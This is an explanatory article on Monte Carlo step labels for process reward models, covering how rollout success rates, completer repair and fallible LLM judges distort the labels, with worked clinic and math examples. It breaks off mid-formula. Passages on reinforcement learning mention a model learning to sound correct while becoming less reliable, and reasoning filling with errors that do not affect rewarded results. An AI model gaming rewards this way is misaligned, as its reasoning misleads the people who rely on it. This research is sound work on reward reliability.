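# Monte Carlo step labels when a fallible model judge grades the rollouts

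## How rollouts turn a final grade into step labels

Monte Carlo step labeling grades the intermediate steps of a language model's work without paying people to read them. A model completes a half-finished piece of reasoning many times, a grader checks each finished version, and the share that ends well becomes the grade of the step where the completions began. That share estimates the chance of ending well from that step, and "Monte Carlo" refers to making such estimates by random sampling. The method comes from mathematics, where a program can compare every final answer with a known correct one. A legal memo or a piece of business advice has no such answer, so people who want step labels for that kind of work use a second language model as the grader, and its mistakes end up in the labels.

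### Why anyone wants labels on steps

A wrong answer at the end of ten steps doesn't show which step went wrong. A right answer can also hide mistakes, since *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) points out that models trained only on final results regularly reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. Labeling each step locates the error and rewards the reasoning itself.

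The labels are used to train a process reward model, which reads a problem and the steps so far and scores each step, usually with the probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model instead gives one score to the whole solution. Lightman and colleagues sampled many solutions per problem, multiplied the step probabilities to score each solution, and kept the one with the highest score. With this method, 78.2% of the chosen answers to a set of competition problems were correct. On recent exam questions in calculus, physics, chemistry and competition mathematics, the process reward model chose correct answers 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an outcome reward model. The team acknowledges that this comparison is loose because the two models had different training sets, but in a smaller experiment on identical solutions, step labels gave better results at every training set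 size. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues on grade-school word problems had found that the two kinds of training worked about equally well, so the benefit probably depends on how hard the problems are.

The scores have uses beyond reranking finished solutions. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that use them to steer the search while a solution is unfinished, and systems that use them in reinforcement learning to reward the model in training after each step instead of only at the end. Bad labels do the most damage in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a process reward model favors steps that merely look plausible, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

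The first large sets of step labels came from people. Lightman and colleagues hired annotators to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and their dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They used people because, they wrote in May 2023, "there is no simple way to automate process supervision," though a simple way appeared seven months later.

### Math-Shepherd, one operation at a time

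Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, proposed to define the quality of a reasoning step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer." They took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs that rates a position by playing on from it many times. The definition turns a question about the content of a step, which needs a reader, into a question about what happens next, which needs only sampling and a way to tell good endings from bad. (A step's potential and its correctness can come apart, since a model may repair an error or spoil a sound start.)

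The procedure starts with a problem, its known answer and a solution written by a model. The solution is first cut into steps, and any consistent rule for cutting will do. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team repeated the procedure on about 500,000 problems and cut wherever the model had left a blank line. The prefix for a step that needs a label is the problem together with all steps up to and including that one, so a five-step solution has five prefixes.

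Next, a language model called the completer independently continues from the prefix to the end of the task K times. Each continuation is a rollout. The completer samples its words at random, so the rollouts differ, and some go wrong where others do not. Wang and colleagues, who write N for K, used Llemma-7B, a small open model built for mathematics, and set K to 8. Labeling every step of a five-step solution then takes 40 rollouts. To avoid running so many, *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses binary search to find the first bad step.

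A checker program then grades each rollout by extracting its final answer and comparing it with the known one. It does not check anything before that answer, so a rollout that reaches 14 through two cancelling mistakes passes if the known answer is 14.

What remains is counting. Let m be the number of rollouts, out of K, that end in the correct answer. Wang and colleagues give two ways to turn m into a label:

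- soft label = m / K
- hard label = 1 if m ≥ 1, and 0 if m = 0

If three of eight rollouts from a step succeed, the soft label is 0.375, which estimates the probability of success from that step. The hard label is 1 because at least one rollout succeeded, so a single lucky success gives the same hard label as eight successes.

Wang and colleagues labeled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K's grade-school word problems and about 270,000 solutions to the harder competition problems of MATH. They trained their process reward model on the hard labels, mostly for convenience, because with two possible labels training reduces to ordinary next-word prediction. Using the model's scores as step-by-step rewards for the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Rewards from an outcome reward model alone raised it to 81.8% and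 31.3%, so the step labels added about two points on each.

### How good the labels were

Wang and colleagues also checked the labels directly, because better training results do not show that the labels are right. They annotated 160 steps from GSM8K by hand and compared their annotations with the automatic labels. With LLaMA2-70B as the completer and K = 4, the hard labels agreed with the human ones 86% of the time. Older automatic methods, which match a step against the steps of a reference solution, agreed 61% to 76% of the time on the same test.

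The accuracy then fell as K grew. Wang and colleagues attribute this to false positives, which do become more likely with more rollouts. If a rollout from some prefix succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of K rollouts succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)^K. A flawed step from which one rollout in five still reaches the right answer therefore gets a positive hard label 59% of the time at K = 4 and 83% of the time at K = 8. The soft label does not have this problem. In the same test it moved steadily closer to the human labels as K rose, although process reward models trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

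The 86% deserves some caution. With 160 steps, the margin of sampling error is about five points either way. The completer had also trained on MetaMATH, an augmented version of the GSM8K training set from which the 160 steps came. When Wang and colleagues removed the questions under test from a completer's training data, the labels got markedly worse. Agreement is also lower on harder material. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) used seven models to write the rollouts and found that hard labels agreed with the human labels of PRM800K only 61% to 67% of the time.

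The method spread anyway. Zhang and colleagues described it in January 2025 as commonly used in practice, and Xie and colleagues called it widely used a year later. In October 2026, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, were still sampling eight rollouts per step for a model that writes software tests. Their checker runs each finished test to see whether it exposes the bug and predicts the correct output.

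### Putting a judge where the checker was

Grading a rollout by running a test or comparing its answer requires a known correct result. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) identifies this as a shared limit of rollout methods, which avoid human labels on steps but still need correct labels for outcomes. Nobody has such labels for a lot of writing and advice. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, observes that fully open-ended tasks often lack both a unique target and a rule for checking, so grading has to rely on human preferences or a learned approximation of them.

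One such stand-in is a judge, a language model that reads a finished output and grades it, with or without a reference answer or a written list of criteria (a rubric). Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, use a judge to label steps for qualities such as how engaging a mathematical explanation is. They first calibrate the judge on a few human ratings, then follow the procedure above, except that m is now the number of rollouts the judge approves.

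Shen and colleagues also count differently. They label a step positive if the judge approves more than half of its rollouts:

- majority label = 1 if m > K / 2, and 0 otherwise

The majority label is a sensible choice when the grader makes mistakes. With eight rollouts, the hard label marks a hopeless step as good if there is even one mistaken approval, whereas the majority label does so only if there are at least five.

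The true success rate, q, is the probability that a rollout from a given prefix is good. The approval rate, a, is the probability that the judge approves a rollout from that prefix. Sampling more rollouts brings the soft label closer to a, even if a differs from q. With a perfect grader, a and q are equal. A program that compares final answers comes fairly close to perfect, though it will sometimes reject a right answer in an unexpected format.

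Two rates describe a judge's errors. The false-acceptance rate, f, is the share of bad outputs that the judge approves, and the false-rejection rate, r, is the share of good outputs that it rejects. Suppose experts have sorted 200 finished outputs into 100 good and 100 bad. A judge that approves 20 of the bad ones and rejects 10 of the good ones has f = 0.20 and r = 0.10.

Discrimination, J, combines the two:

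- J = 1 − f − r

J equals the approval rate among good outputs, 1 − r, minus the approval rate among bad ones, f. The judge just described approves 90% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad, so J = 0.70. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that approves 70% of both good and bad outputs has J = 0, and its verdicts carry no information about quality, however reasonable each one may sound. Accuracy can be high even when J is 0. If nine outputs in ten are bad, a judge that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but f = 0 and r = 1, so J = 0.

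### A five-step answer with an error in step 3

Suppose the manager of a clinic asks a model whether to move all appointment booking online, and attaches the staffing figures and a patient survey. The model writes five steps of argument and then a recommendation, so even a rollout from the fifth step has text left to generate. In step 3, the model misreads the survey and states that 8% of patients have no internet access, when the survey figure is 38%.

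A finished answer counts as good if people who run clinics would accept both the recommendation and the reasons for it, given the survey and time to check it. The table gives the true success rate after each step. Its last three columns show the labels a perfect grader would produce from eight rollouts if the number of good rollouts equaled its expected value, rounded to the nearest whole number.

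| Step | What the step does | True success rate q | Good rollouts out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists what the decision depends on | 0.60 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Works out the staff time saved | 0.65 | 5 | 0.625 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Misreads the survey: 8% instead of 38% | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Infers that few patients would lose access | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
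| 5 | Comes down in favor of online-only booking | 0.20 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |

The success rate starts at 0.60 rather than 1 because the completer can make mistakes even after a sound beginning. It falls by 0.40 at step 3, but not to zero, because one rollout in four goes back to the survey and corrects the figure. Step 4 follows from the wrong figure and doesn't lower the rate further. The hard label is positive at every step, so it doesn't reflect the error even though this grader never makes a mistake. The soft and majority labels both do.

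The same rollouts are harder for a judge to grade. Most of those that start after step 3 are fluent and well organized but rely on a wrong figure, and a judge will catch the error only if it compares the figure with the survey.

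## What a rollout label measures when the grader is perfect

Step 3 of the clinic answer misreads the survey, so it is wrong, yet its true success rate q is 0.25. A judge that misses some bad endings might have an approval rate a of 0.40. If it happens to approve four of eight rollouts, the soft label is 0.50.

| Quantity | What it depends on | Value at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | the step, and the task and steps before it | wrong |
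| True success rate q | all of that, plus the completer | 0.25 |
| Approval rate a | all of that, plus the judge | 0.40 |
| Soft label | all of that, plus the luck of K samples | 0.50 |

With few rollouts, the soft label may be far from a. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the procedure could produce a different count, so a process reward model that learns to match each fraction exactly may be learning noise. The gap between correctness and q would remain even with a perfect grader and a million rollouts.

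### How a success rate departs from correctness

Xie and colleagues give an example of a wrong step with a high score. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution divides by 3 and 7, leaving 481, which it treats as prime. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the answer is 40, not 484. Their process reward model, trained on rollout labels, gave the false step 88.9 out of 100, probably because the completers behind its training labels often repaired such mistakes.

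The same model gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23. Xie and colleagues attribute the score to rollouts that went wrong after that step. That is plausible, though a trained model's score for a single step is weak evidence about the labels it was trained on.

A step can also be valid but useless. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the step "4 − 3 = 1" is correct, but it leaves 1, 1 and 2, which can make at most 4. Unless the completer undoes the step, q is zero.

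The q of a step depends on the completer as well as the step. Suppose a completer reaches the right answer from a sound prefix with probability s, and notices and repairs a wrong step with probability p. Ignoring lucky cancellations, q is about s after a sound step and about p × s after a wrong one. A weak completer with s = 0.5 and p = 0.1 gives 0.50 and 0.05, which are easy to tell apart. A strong one with s = 0.95 and p = 0.9 gives 0.95 and 0.86, which eight rollouts would rarely separate. The wrong step also has a higher q under the strong completer than the sound step has under the weak one.

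So a better completer does not necessarily produce better labels. In Xie and colleagues' comparison with PRM800K, labels from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model matched the annotators' labels on 65.5% of steps, compared with 61.0% and 63.1% for general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Whether this dependence is a defect depends on what the estimate is for. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) estimates success rates in the same way to teach a model how confident to be in its own answers, which requires estimates specific to that model. Xie and colleagues want to know whether a step is right, and they argue that the answer should not change with the model that continues from it.

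### Discounting the successes that came from repairs

Xie and colleagues tried to bring rollout labels closer to correctness in two stages. They started with 128,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and PRM800K, about a million steps in total. They then generated eight rollouts per step with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 mathematics model and assigned hard labels.

The first stage targets wrong steps that got positive labels. A language model checks every rollout that reached the right answer to see whether the later text had to correct a flaw in the step. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The hard label is then based on the revised count, so a wrong step stays positive only if at least one rollout succeeded and the model found no such correction in it.

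This raised agreement with the PRM800K annotators for all seven completers. For the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 68.2% and F1 from 0.521 to 0.685. (F1 combines the share of flagged steps that are flagged correctly with the share of steps needing a flag that get one.) These figures imply that, out of every 100 steps, the filter caught about 13 more wrong ones and turned about 6 correct ones negative. This estimate assumes that F1 measures the detection of wrong steps, the only reading that fits a filter that can turn successes into failures but not the reverse. With a 14-billion-parameter model as the filter, the figures were about 14 and 4. So even in mathematics, where a checker grades the answers, this remedy brings in a fallible judge, whose mistakes turn some correct steps negative.

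Labels for correct steps with failed rollouts are harder to fix, because a later failure doesn't show whether the earlier step was sound. Xie and colleagues address these in the second stage by training a process reward model on the filtered labels and using it to score every step again. Where its score differs from the label by more than a threshold, they replace the label with the score. They then train a new model on the updated labels. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

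The replacement helps only if a large disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad model. Xie and colleagues defend that assumption by saying that the filter leaves little noise. But in their comparison with PRM800K, about 31% of the filtered labels from the completer they used still disagreed with the human labels, so the second stage may entrench some errors while removing others.

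They tested the resulting models on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematical solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. A model has to find that step or recognize that the solution has no error. Its score, also called F1, is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The model trained on the raw rollout labels averaged 30.4, the filter raised this to 44.3, and the relabeling rounds raised it to 57.4. GPT-4o, prompted to find the errors itself, scored 61.9.

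The gain was much smaller when the models chose among finished answers. Xie and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each problem and let a process reward model pick one. Accuracy was 71.5% with the raw labels, 74.7% after the filter and 75.9% after relabeling. Taking the model's single most likely answer gave 72.7%, so selecting with the raw labels was worse than not selecting at all. A majority vote among the eight answers gave 75.8% without any reward model. Better labels clearly helped to locate errors, but on this evidence they gave little advantage over a majority vote in choosing answers. Xie and colleagues did not test the labels as rewards in reinforcement learning.

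### Where the mislabeled steps are

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, asked which problems produce the bad labels. They took the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions and four completers, two from the Llama family and two Qwen mathematics models. Each completer wrote eight rollouts per step, and the first step with no successes became the predicted location of the error. Ding and colleagues then compared this location with the one people had marked. They also had each completer answer every question 16 times from scratch, and called the share of right answers its self-confidence on that question. (The name is a little misleading, since the measure is a success rate and needs the answer key.)

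Predicted errors that came too early were usually on questions with low self-confidence. The completer could not finish the problem even from a correct prefix, so a correct step looked like the first mistake. For the stronger Qwen model, predictions that came too late were concentrated on questions with high self-confidence, because the model kept repairing errors until too many had accumulated. For the Llama model, late predictions were spread more evenly. On high-confidence questions, most wrong predictions fell only a step or two after the true error.

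SCAN's remedy follows from this pattern and needs no outside judge. It discards questions on which the completer's self-confidence is low. For the rest, it labels every step positive if the solution's answer is right and runs rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. In those solutions, steps well before the predicted error get a hard label. For the two steps just before it, where the true error is most likely to be, the label is the success rate divided by the self-confidence, capped at 1.

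Suppose a five-step solution has success rates of 1, 0.875, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 on a question where self-confidence is 0.8. The predicted error is at step 5. Steps 1 and 2 get a label of 1, step 3 gets 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, step 4 gets 0.25 / 0.8 ≈ 0.31, and step 5 gets 0.

Dividing by self-confidence corrects for a weak completer but not for one that repairs mistakes. In the notation above, self-confidence is roughly s, so a sound step scores about s / s = 1 however weak the completer is. A wrong step scores about p, which is still close to 1 if the completer repairs nearly everything. Handling that case depends on the softer labels near the predicted error, which help only if the completer stops repairing the mistake within a step or two.

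Ding and colleagues estimated the effect on ProcessBench, because nobody had labeled the solutions they generated for training. The share of noisy samples fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as completer, and from 51.8% to 29.4% with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Some of that reduction presumably comes from discarding the questions the completers found hard. That may be a problem for a pipeline meant for difficult work, since the discarded questions could be the ones that matter.

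A process reward model trained on 197,000 SCAN samples scored 59.1 on ProcessBench. Ding and colleagues compared this with the 19.9 that the underlying Qwen model scored when they prompted it to find errors without further training. A fairer baseline is the 28.9 that the same Qwen model scored after training on Math-Shepherd's larger set of ordinary rollout labels, and the improvement over that is still large.

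The average also doesn't show the SCAN model's weakness on flawless solutions to Olympiad problems. The model recognized only 47.8% of them as free of errors, while a model trained on PRM800K's human labels recognized 87.3%. That is what one would expect if the SCAN model's scores still partly reflected how hard the rest of the problem is.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors in solutions with correct final answers, because it never examines their steps. They also conclude that the completer has to match the difficulty of the task. A very strong completer succeeds from any prefix on an easy problem, and a weak one fails from any prefix on an Olympiad problem, so in both cases the labels carry almost no information about the steps.

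### Which of the two a label should track

Both teams count any difference between the label and the step's correctness as noise. That is reasonable if the label is supposed to find mistakes, but some systems use step scores to decide which unfinished solution to continue, and those systems may need the success rate.

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, argued for scoring partial solutions by their success rate. They studied a search in which a model proposes several next steps, a scorer ranks the partial solutions, and only the best ones continue. They compared a scorer trained on whether each step was correct, one trained on whether each step was correct and also helped to reach the answer, and one trained only on outcomes. For the outcome scorer, every step of a solution got a 1 if the final answer was right and a 0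 if it wasn't. The prediction that minimizes squared error on these labels is the average outcome of all solutions that share a prefix, which is the prefix's success rate, with the training solutions serving as the rollouts.

In the Game of 24, the correctness scorer did not guide the search successfully, but the other two scorers did. The outcome scorer raised the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 11% to 78.7% with 20 sampled paths. On GSM8K's word problems, the outcome and correctness scorers performed almost equally, with 65.8% and 65.9% of final candidates right. The results probably differ because valid steps are useful more often in GSM8K, where the labels for "correct" and for "correct and helpful" agreed on 98.6% of steps, compared with only 56.9% in the Game of 24.

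The correctness scorer did well on the Game of 24 when it picked from 100 finished solutions, reaching 93.3%. This makes sense, because a finished solution is correct if every step in it is correct. An unfinished solution can have only correct steps so far and still have no way to reach 24.

A label based on the success rate can use either its level or its change. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, observe that ordinary hard labels don't distinguish a step that raises the success rate from 10% to 50% from one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. They tried labels based on the change, including one that is positive when the ratio of the rate after the step to the rate before it exceeds a threshold. In the clinic example, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.65, or 0.38, at step 3 and 1 at step 4, so the blame falls on the misreading at step 3 and not on the inference that follows from it.

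For a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it grades a step, the two change-based labels gave ProcessBench scores of 61.9 and 60.5, against 53.8 for ordinary hard labels. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 34.8 and 36.2, against 36.1 for hard labels, so the advantage may depend on how capable the model is. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a related scheme that uses a second model to measure improvement over the previous step and adds a term for it to the success rate.

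Step 4 of the clinic answer is also hard to label as correct or incorrect, because its inference is sound but uses the wrong figure from step 3. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* avoids such cases by predicting only the position of the first error, since the meaning of "correct" can become ambiguous after that point. The success rate is still defined after an error, because every prefix has one.

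Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, add the correctness of the steps so far to a weighted estimate of future success. The score is modeled on A*, a search algorithm that ranks a route by the cost so far plus the estimated cost still to come. They got the correctness labels from a large language model, DeepSeek-V3, and the success labels from rollouts or final outcomes.

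On PRMBench, a benchmark for detecting errors in steps, the correctness model alone was better at catching errors in early steps, and the success model alone was better in later ones. An early error leaves many steps in which to repair it, which may be why it barely changes the success rate. When choosing among 128 to 512 finished solutions, a scorer trained on correctness and one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, both with the same 7-billion-parameter base model, each averaged 66.3% across three test sets. The combined scorer averaged 68.3%. *SCPRM* (2026) uses a similar sum of past and expected future reward for answering questions from databases of linked facts.

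Success rate seems most useful as a step label for search when the model that completes the rollouts will also finish the work, because the label then estimates that model's chance of succeeding from each step. It is less useful when another model takes over, since that model's success rates may differ. In reinforcement learning, a model that can repair 90% of its mistakes would get almost as much reward for a wrong step as for a sound one, so its written reasoning could fill up with errors that never affect its results. Anyone who relies on that reasoning as well as the answer would want steps labeled for correctness instead.

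### What "correct" could mean in an essay

A step in an essay or a research plan can contain a plain mistake, such as a misread survey, but most of what makes such a step good or bad isn't a matter of correctness. An essay may open with the strongest objection to its own thesis or hold it back until the end. A research plan may begin with 30 interviews or go straight to a prototype. Neither choice is correct or incorrect in itself, but the finished work may be more likely to be good after one than after the other, which is a difference in q.

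Taking q as the definition removes some of the earlier puzzles. If only the finished essay counts, a bad idea in the working notes that the writer later drops has done no harm, and there is no hidden fact about its correctness that the label fails to capture. But the completer still matters as much as before. An ambitious research plan may have a q of 0.2 with a weak model and 0.7 with a strong one, while a modest plan gets 0.5 with both. Labels made with the weak model would teach a process reward model to score the modest plan higher, even if the strong model will carry out the plan.

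Some fields do have an independent standard for steps. *FaithMed* (2026), which trains models in evidence-based medicine, scores each step against the parts of a rubric that apply to it. It scores the first step on how the model asked the question, a search on how the model acquired evidence, later steps on how it appraised and applied that evidence, and the final answer on its assessment. A step can then be good even if the final answer is wrong. This works because medicine has an agreed account of how to reason from evidence. Such a rubric would be harder to write for the order of arguments in an essay.

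Where no such standard exists, the remedies above are hard to apply or check. Xie and colleagues and Ding and colleagues relied on thousands of mathematical solutions in which people had marked the wrong steps to show that their labels had improved, and SCAN also needs an answer key to compute self-confidence. Even in mathematics, the model trained on SCAN's labels found 15 of 20 calculation errors but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. Essays and plans mostly go wrong through logical and conceptual errors. The available test of a step label for an essay or plan is whether it predicts how good competent people judge the finished work to be.

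## When the judge errs at the same rate after every step

The simplest assumption about a fallible judge is that its error rates are the same after every step. The judge introduced earlier would then approve 20% of bad clinic recommendations and reject 10% of good ones, whether a rollout starts after step 1 or after step 5. Real judges' error rates probably vary, but the assumption gives an exact formula for the label and is a common starting point in research on noisy grades. For example, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that a grader's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is right.

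### From the success rate to the approval rate

Suppose the completer writes 1,000 rollouts from step 3 of the clinic answer, where q is 0.25. About 250 are good and 750 are bad. The judge approves 90% of the good ones, which is 225, and 20% of the bad ones, which is 150. It therefore approves 375 in total, so a is 0.375. For any step, the same calculation is:

- a = (1 − r) × q + f × (1 − q)

Collecting the terms in q gives:

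- a = f + (1 − f − r) × q = f + Jq

The approval rate rises linearly with the true success rate, from f when no rollout from the step is good to 1 − r when every rollout is good. Any label made with the clinic judge therefore estimates a number between 0.20 and 0.90, and J is the width of that range, 0.70.

| Step | True success rate q | Approval rate a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.655 |
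| 3 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The soft label equals a on average, so it puts the five steps in the right order. But the judge's errors shrink every difference between steps to J times its true size. The fall at step 3 is 0.40 in the true success rate but 0.28 in the approval rate, so the fall is harder to see in a handful of rollouts. If J were 0, a would equal f at every step, and if J were negative, the order would reverse.

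The judge's errors also shift the success rates themselves, by different amounts at different steps. Step 1 rises only from 0.60 to 0.62, while step 5 rises from 0.20 to 0.34. The judged rate equals the true rate q only at q = f / (f + r), which is 0.67 for this judge. The judged rate is too high when q is below that value and too low when q is above it.

The error f cancels when a method subtracts one approval rate from another, but not when it divides them. In the clinic example, the ratio of the rate after step 3 to the rate before it is 0.57 with this judge instead of 0.38, so a rule that flags any step that cuts the rate by at least half would miss the misreading. SCAN has the same problem because it divides a success rate by the completer's self-confidence. If the self-confidence is 0.60, a step with no chance of success should get 0, but with this judge it gets about 0.20 / 0.62 =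 0.32.

Judge errors can reverse the order of whole solutions ranked by the product of their step scores. Two steps with success rates of 1 and 0.1 have a product of 0.10, which is less than the 0.12 for two steps at 0.35 each. The judge's approval rates for the same pairs give products of 0.24 and 0.20, so the worse pair ranks higher. Anyone who knows f and r can invert the formula to recover q, but most pipelines have no reliable figures for either.

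### How the labeling rule changes the damage

Hard labels are most vulnerable to false acceptances, because a single approval is enough to label a step as good. The clinic judge approves each rollout from a hopeless step with probability 0.20, so the chance of at least one approval in eight rollouts is 1 − 0.8^8, or about 0.83. With 16 rollouts it is about 0.97.

With a perfect grader, the hard label is a crude but meaningful indicator of whether a step can succeed at all. If f is above zero, the label tends towards "yes" for every step as K grows.

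The rule worked tolerably in mathematics because answer checkers hardly ever accept a wrong answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are right. The checkers reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average, but this has little effect on a hard label. If half the rollouts from a step are good and the grader rejects 10% of those, the chance of at least one approval in eight rollouts falls only from 99.6% to 99.2%. Replacing the checker with a judge while keeping the hard label exposes the rule to false approvals, the type of error it handles worst.

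A majority label asks instead whether the approval rate is above one half. With enough rollouts, a step gets a positive label if f + Jq > 0.5, which means:

- q > (0.5 − f) / J

For the clinic judge, the cut-off is 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, compared with 0.50 for a perfect grader. The cut-off stays at 0.50 if f and r are equal, falls if the judge is too lenient, and rises if it is too strict. With enough rollouts, a judge that approves more than half of bad outputs will give every step a positive majority label, and a judge that rejects more than half of good outputs will give every step a negative one.

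With eight rollouts, the cut-off is gradual. A four-four tie counts as negative, so a step has a 50% chance of a positive label when q is about 0.51 with this judge, or 0.56 with a perfect grader. The table gives the chance of a positive label from eight rollouts.

| Step | q | Hard label, perfect grader | Hard label, judge | Majority label, perfect grader | Majority label, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
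| 1 | 0.60 | over 99% | over 99% | 59% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.65 | over 99% | over 99% | 71% | 72% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.25 | 90% | 98% | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 83% | 96% | 1% | 9% |
| A hopeless step | 0 | 0% | 83% | 0% | 1% |

A process reward model trained on many labels of one kind learns roughly the chances in that label's column. In principle, then, even hard labels preserve the ranking of the steps. But the misreading at step 3 lowers the hard-label chance only from over 99% to 98%, a difference that a trained model could easily miss. In the majority column, it lowers the chance from 72% to 14%.

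The majority label does this well partly because its cut-off happens to lie between steps 2 and 3. It is much worse at separating steps on the same side of the cut-off. A step with a success rate of 0.25 gets a negative label 86% of the time and a hopeless one 99% of the time, while their average soft labels, 0.375 and 0.20, are further apart. The majority label also marks step 1, which is sound, as negative 36% of the time, because that step's success rate is not far above the cut-off and there are only eight rollouts. The judge's errors don't explain this, since the figure would be 41% with a perfect grader.

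### Two measured verifiers with opposite errors

J alone doesn't determine how well a judge will label steps, because the hard label is sensitive mainly to f and the majority label to both rates. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) measured two verifiers that show how large the effect can be. Both are reward models that score a finished mathematical answer, and a threshold turns each score into an approval or a rejection.

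The team set aside a fifth of the GSM8K training problems, nearly 1,500. They made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers in them and counted each verifier's mistakes on the two halves. AceMath-7B-RM, from Nvidia, approved 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Llama3.1-8B-ORM, from the open-source project RLHFlow, approved 21.6% and rejected 32.4%. The lower half of the table applies the formulas above to those rates, with eight rollouts in every row but the last.

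| | AceMath-7B-RM | Llama3.1-8B-ORM |
|---|---|---|
| False-acceptance rate f | 2.0% | 21.6% |
| False-rejection rate r | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| Discrimination J | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| Hopeless step gets a positive hard label | 15% | 86% |
| Hopeless step gets a positive majority label | under 0.1% | 1% |
| Step with q = 1 gets a positive majority label | 61% | 76% |
| Majority cut-off with many rollouts | 0.82 | 0.62 |

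The difference in J is moderate, but hard labels are usable with AceMath and close to useless with the Llama model. Majority labels work better with the Llama model. AceMath rejects so many correct answers that even a step from which every rollout succeeds gets a negative majority label about four times in ten. On these figures, a strict verifier suits hard labels, and majority labels need both error rates to be well below one half.

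I don't expect these exact rates to hold in a real pipeline. Wrong answers made by changing a number differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own, which may be harder for a verifier to catch. Part of the contrast could also come from the thresholds, because a higher threshold lowers f and raises r for the same scores.

The error rates that Cai and colleagues published don't belong in this comparison because they aren't f and r. Cai and colleagues had a language model judge one answer by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, and report 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Gupta and Joshi repeat both numbers in the same passage as AceMath's 2.0% and 39.2%. If 33.6% and 16.2% were f and r, J would be 0.50, not far from AceMath's, and hopeless steps would get positive hard labels 96% of the time.

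But the two percentages are shares of all 500 answers. The judge approved 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones, so f is 168 divided by the number of wrong answers, and r is 81 divided by the number of right ones. The paper also reports that the model's accuracy on MATH-500 is 52.0%, which implies about 240 wrong answers and 260 right ones. Then f is about 70%, r is about 31%, and J is close to zero.

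The split between right and wrong answers is uncertain because the 52.0% is an average over repeated sampling and may not match the answers the judge graded. This hardly affects the conclusion, since with 168 and 81 mistakes no split of the 500 answers gives a J above 0.04. The judge was right on 251 of the 500, about what random guessing would give. With f at 70%, hard and majority labels would both be positive for most hopeless steps, and soft labels would be about 0.70 at every step.

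This judge was probably weak, since the one in the paper's main experiments has only 1.5 billion parameters. A rule-based checker graded the same answers, rejecting 52 right ones and approving no wrong ones.

### How far J predicts learning from noisy grades

The best evidence on J as a predictor comes from reinforcement learning, where the reward is a grader's verdict on a finished answer. None of the studies below tests Monte Carlo step labels, so their evidence about these labels is indirect.

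Most of them use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model in training writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer is rewarded by how far its grade is above or below the group average, usually divided by the spread of the grades. On average, a fallible grader adds f to every grade and multiplies the difference between good and bad answers by J. Subtracting the group average removes only the f.

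Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over the course of training. Let p be the probability that the model gives a bad answer to some problem, η the learning rate, and σ the standard deviation of the noisy grades. In their simplified model, p changes at the rate:
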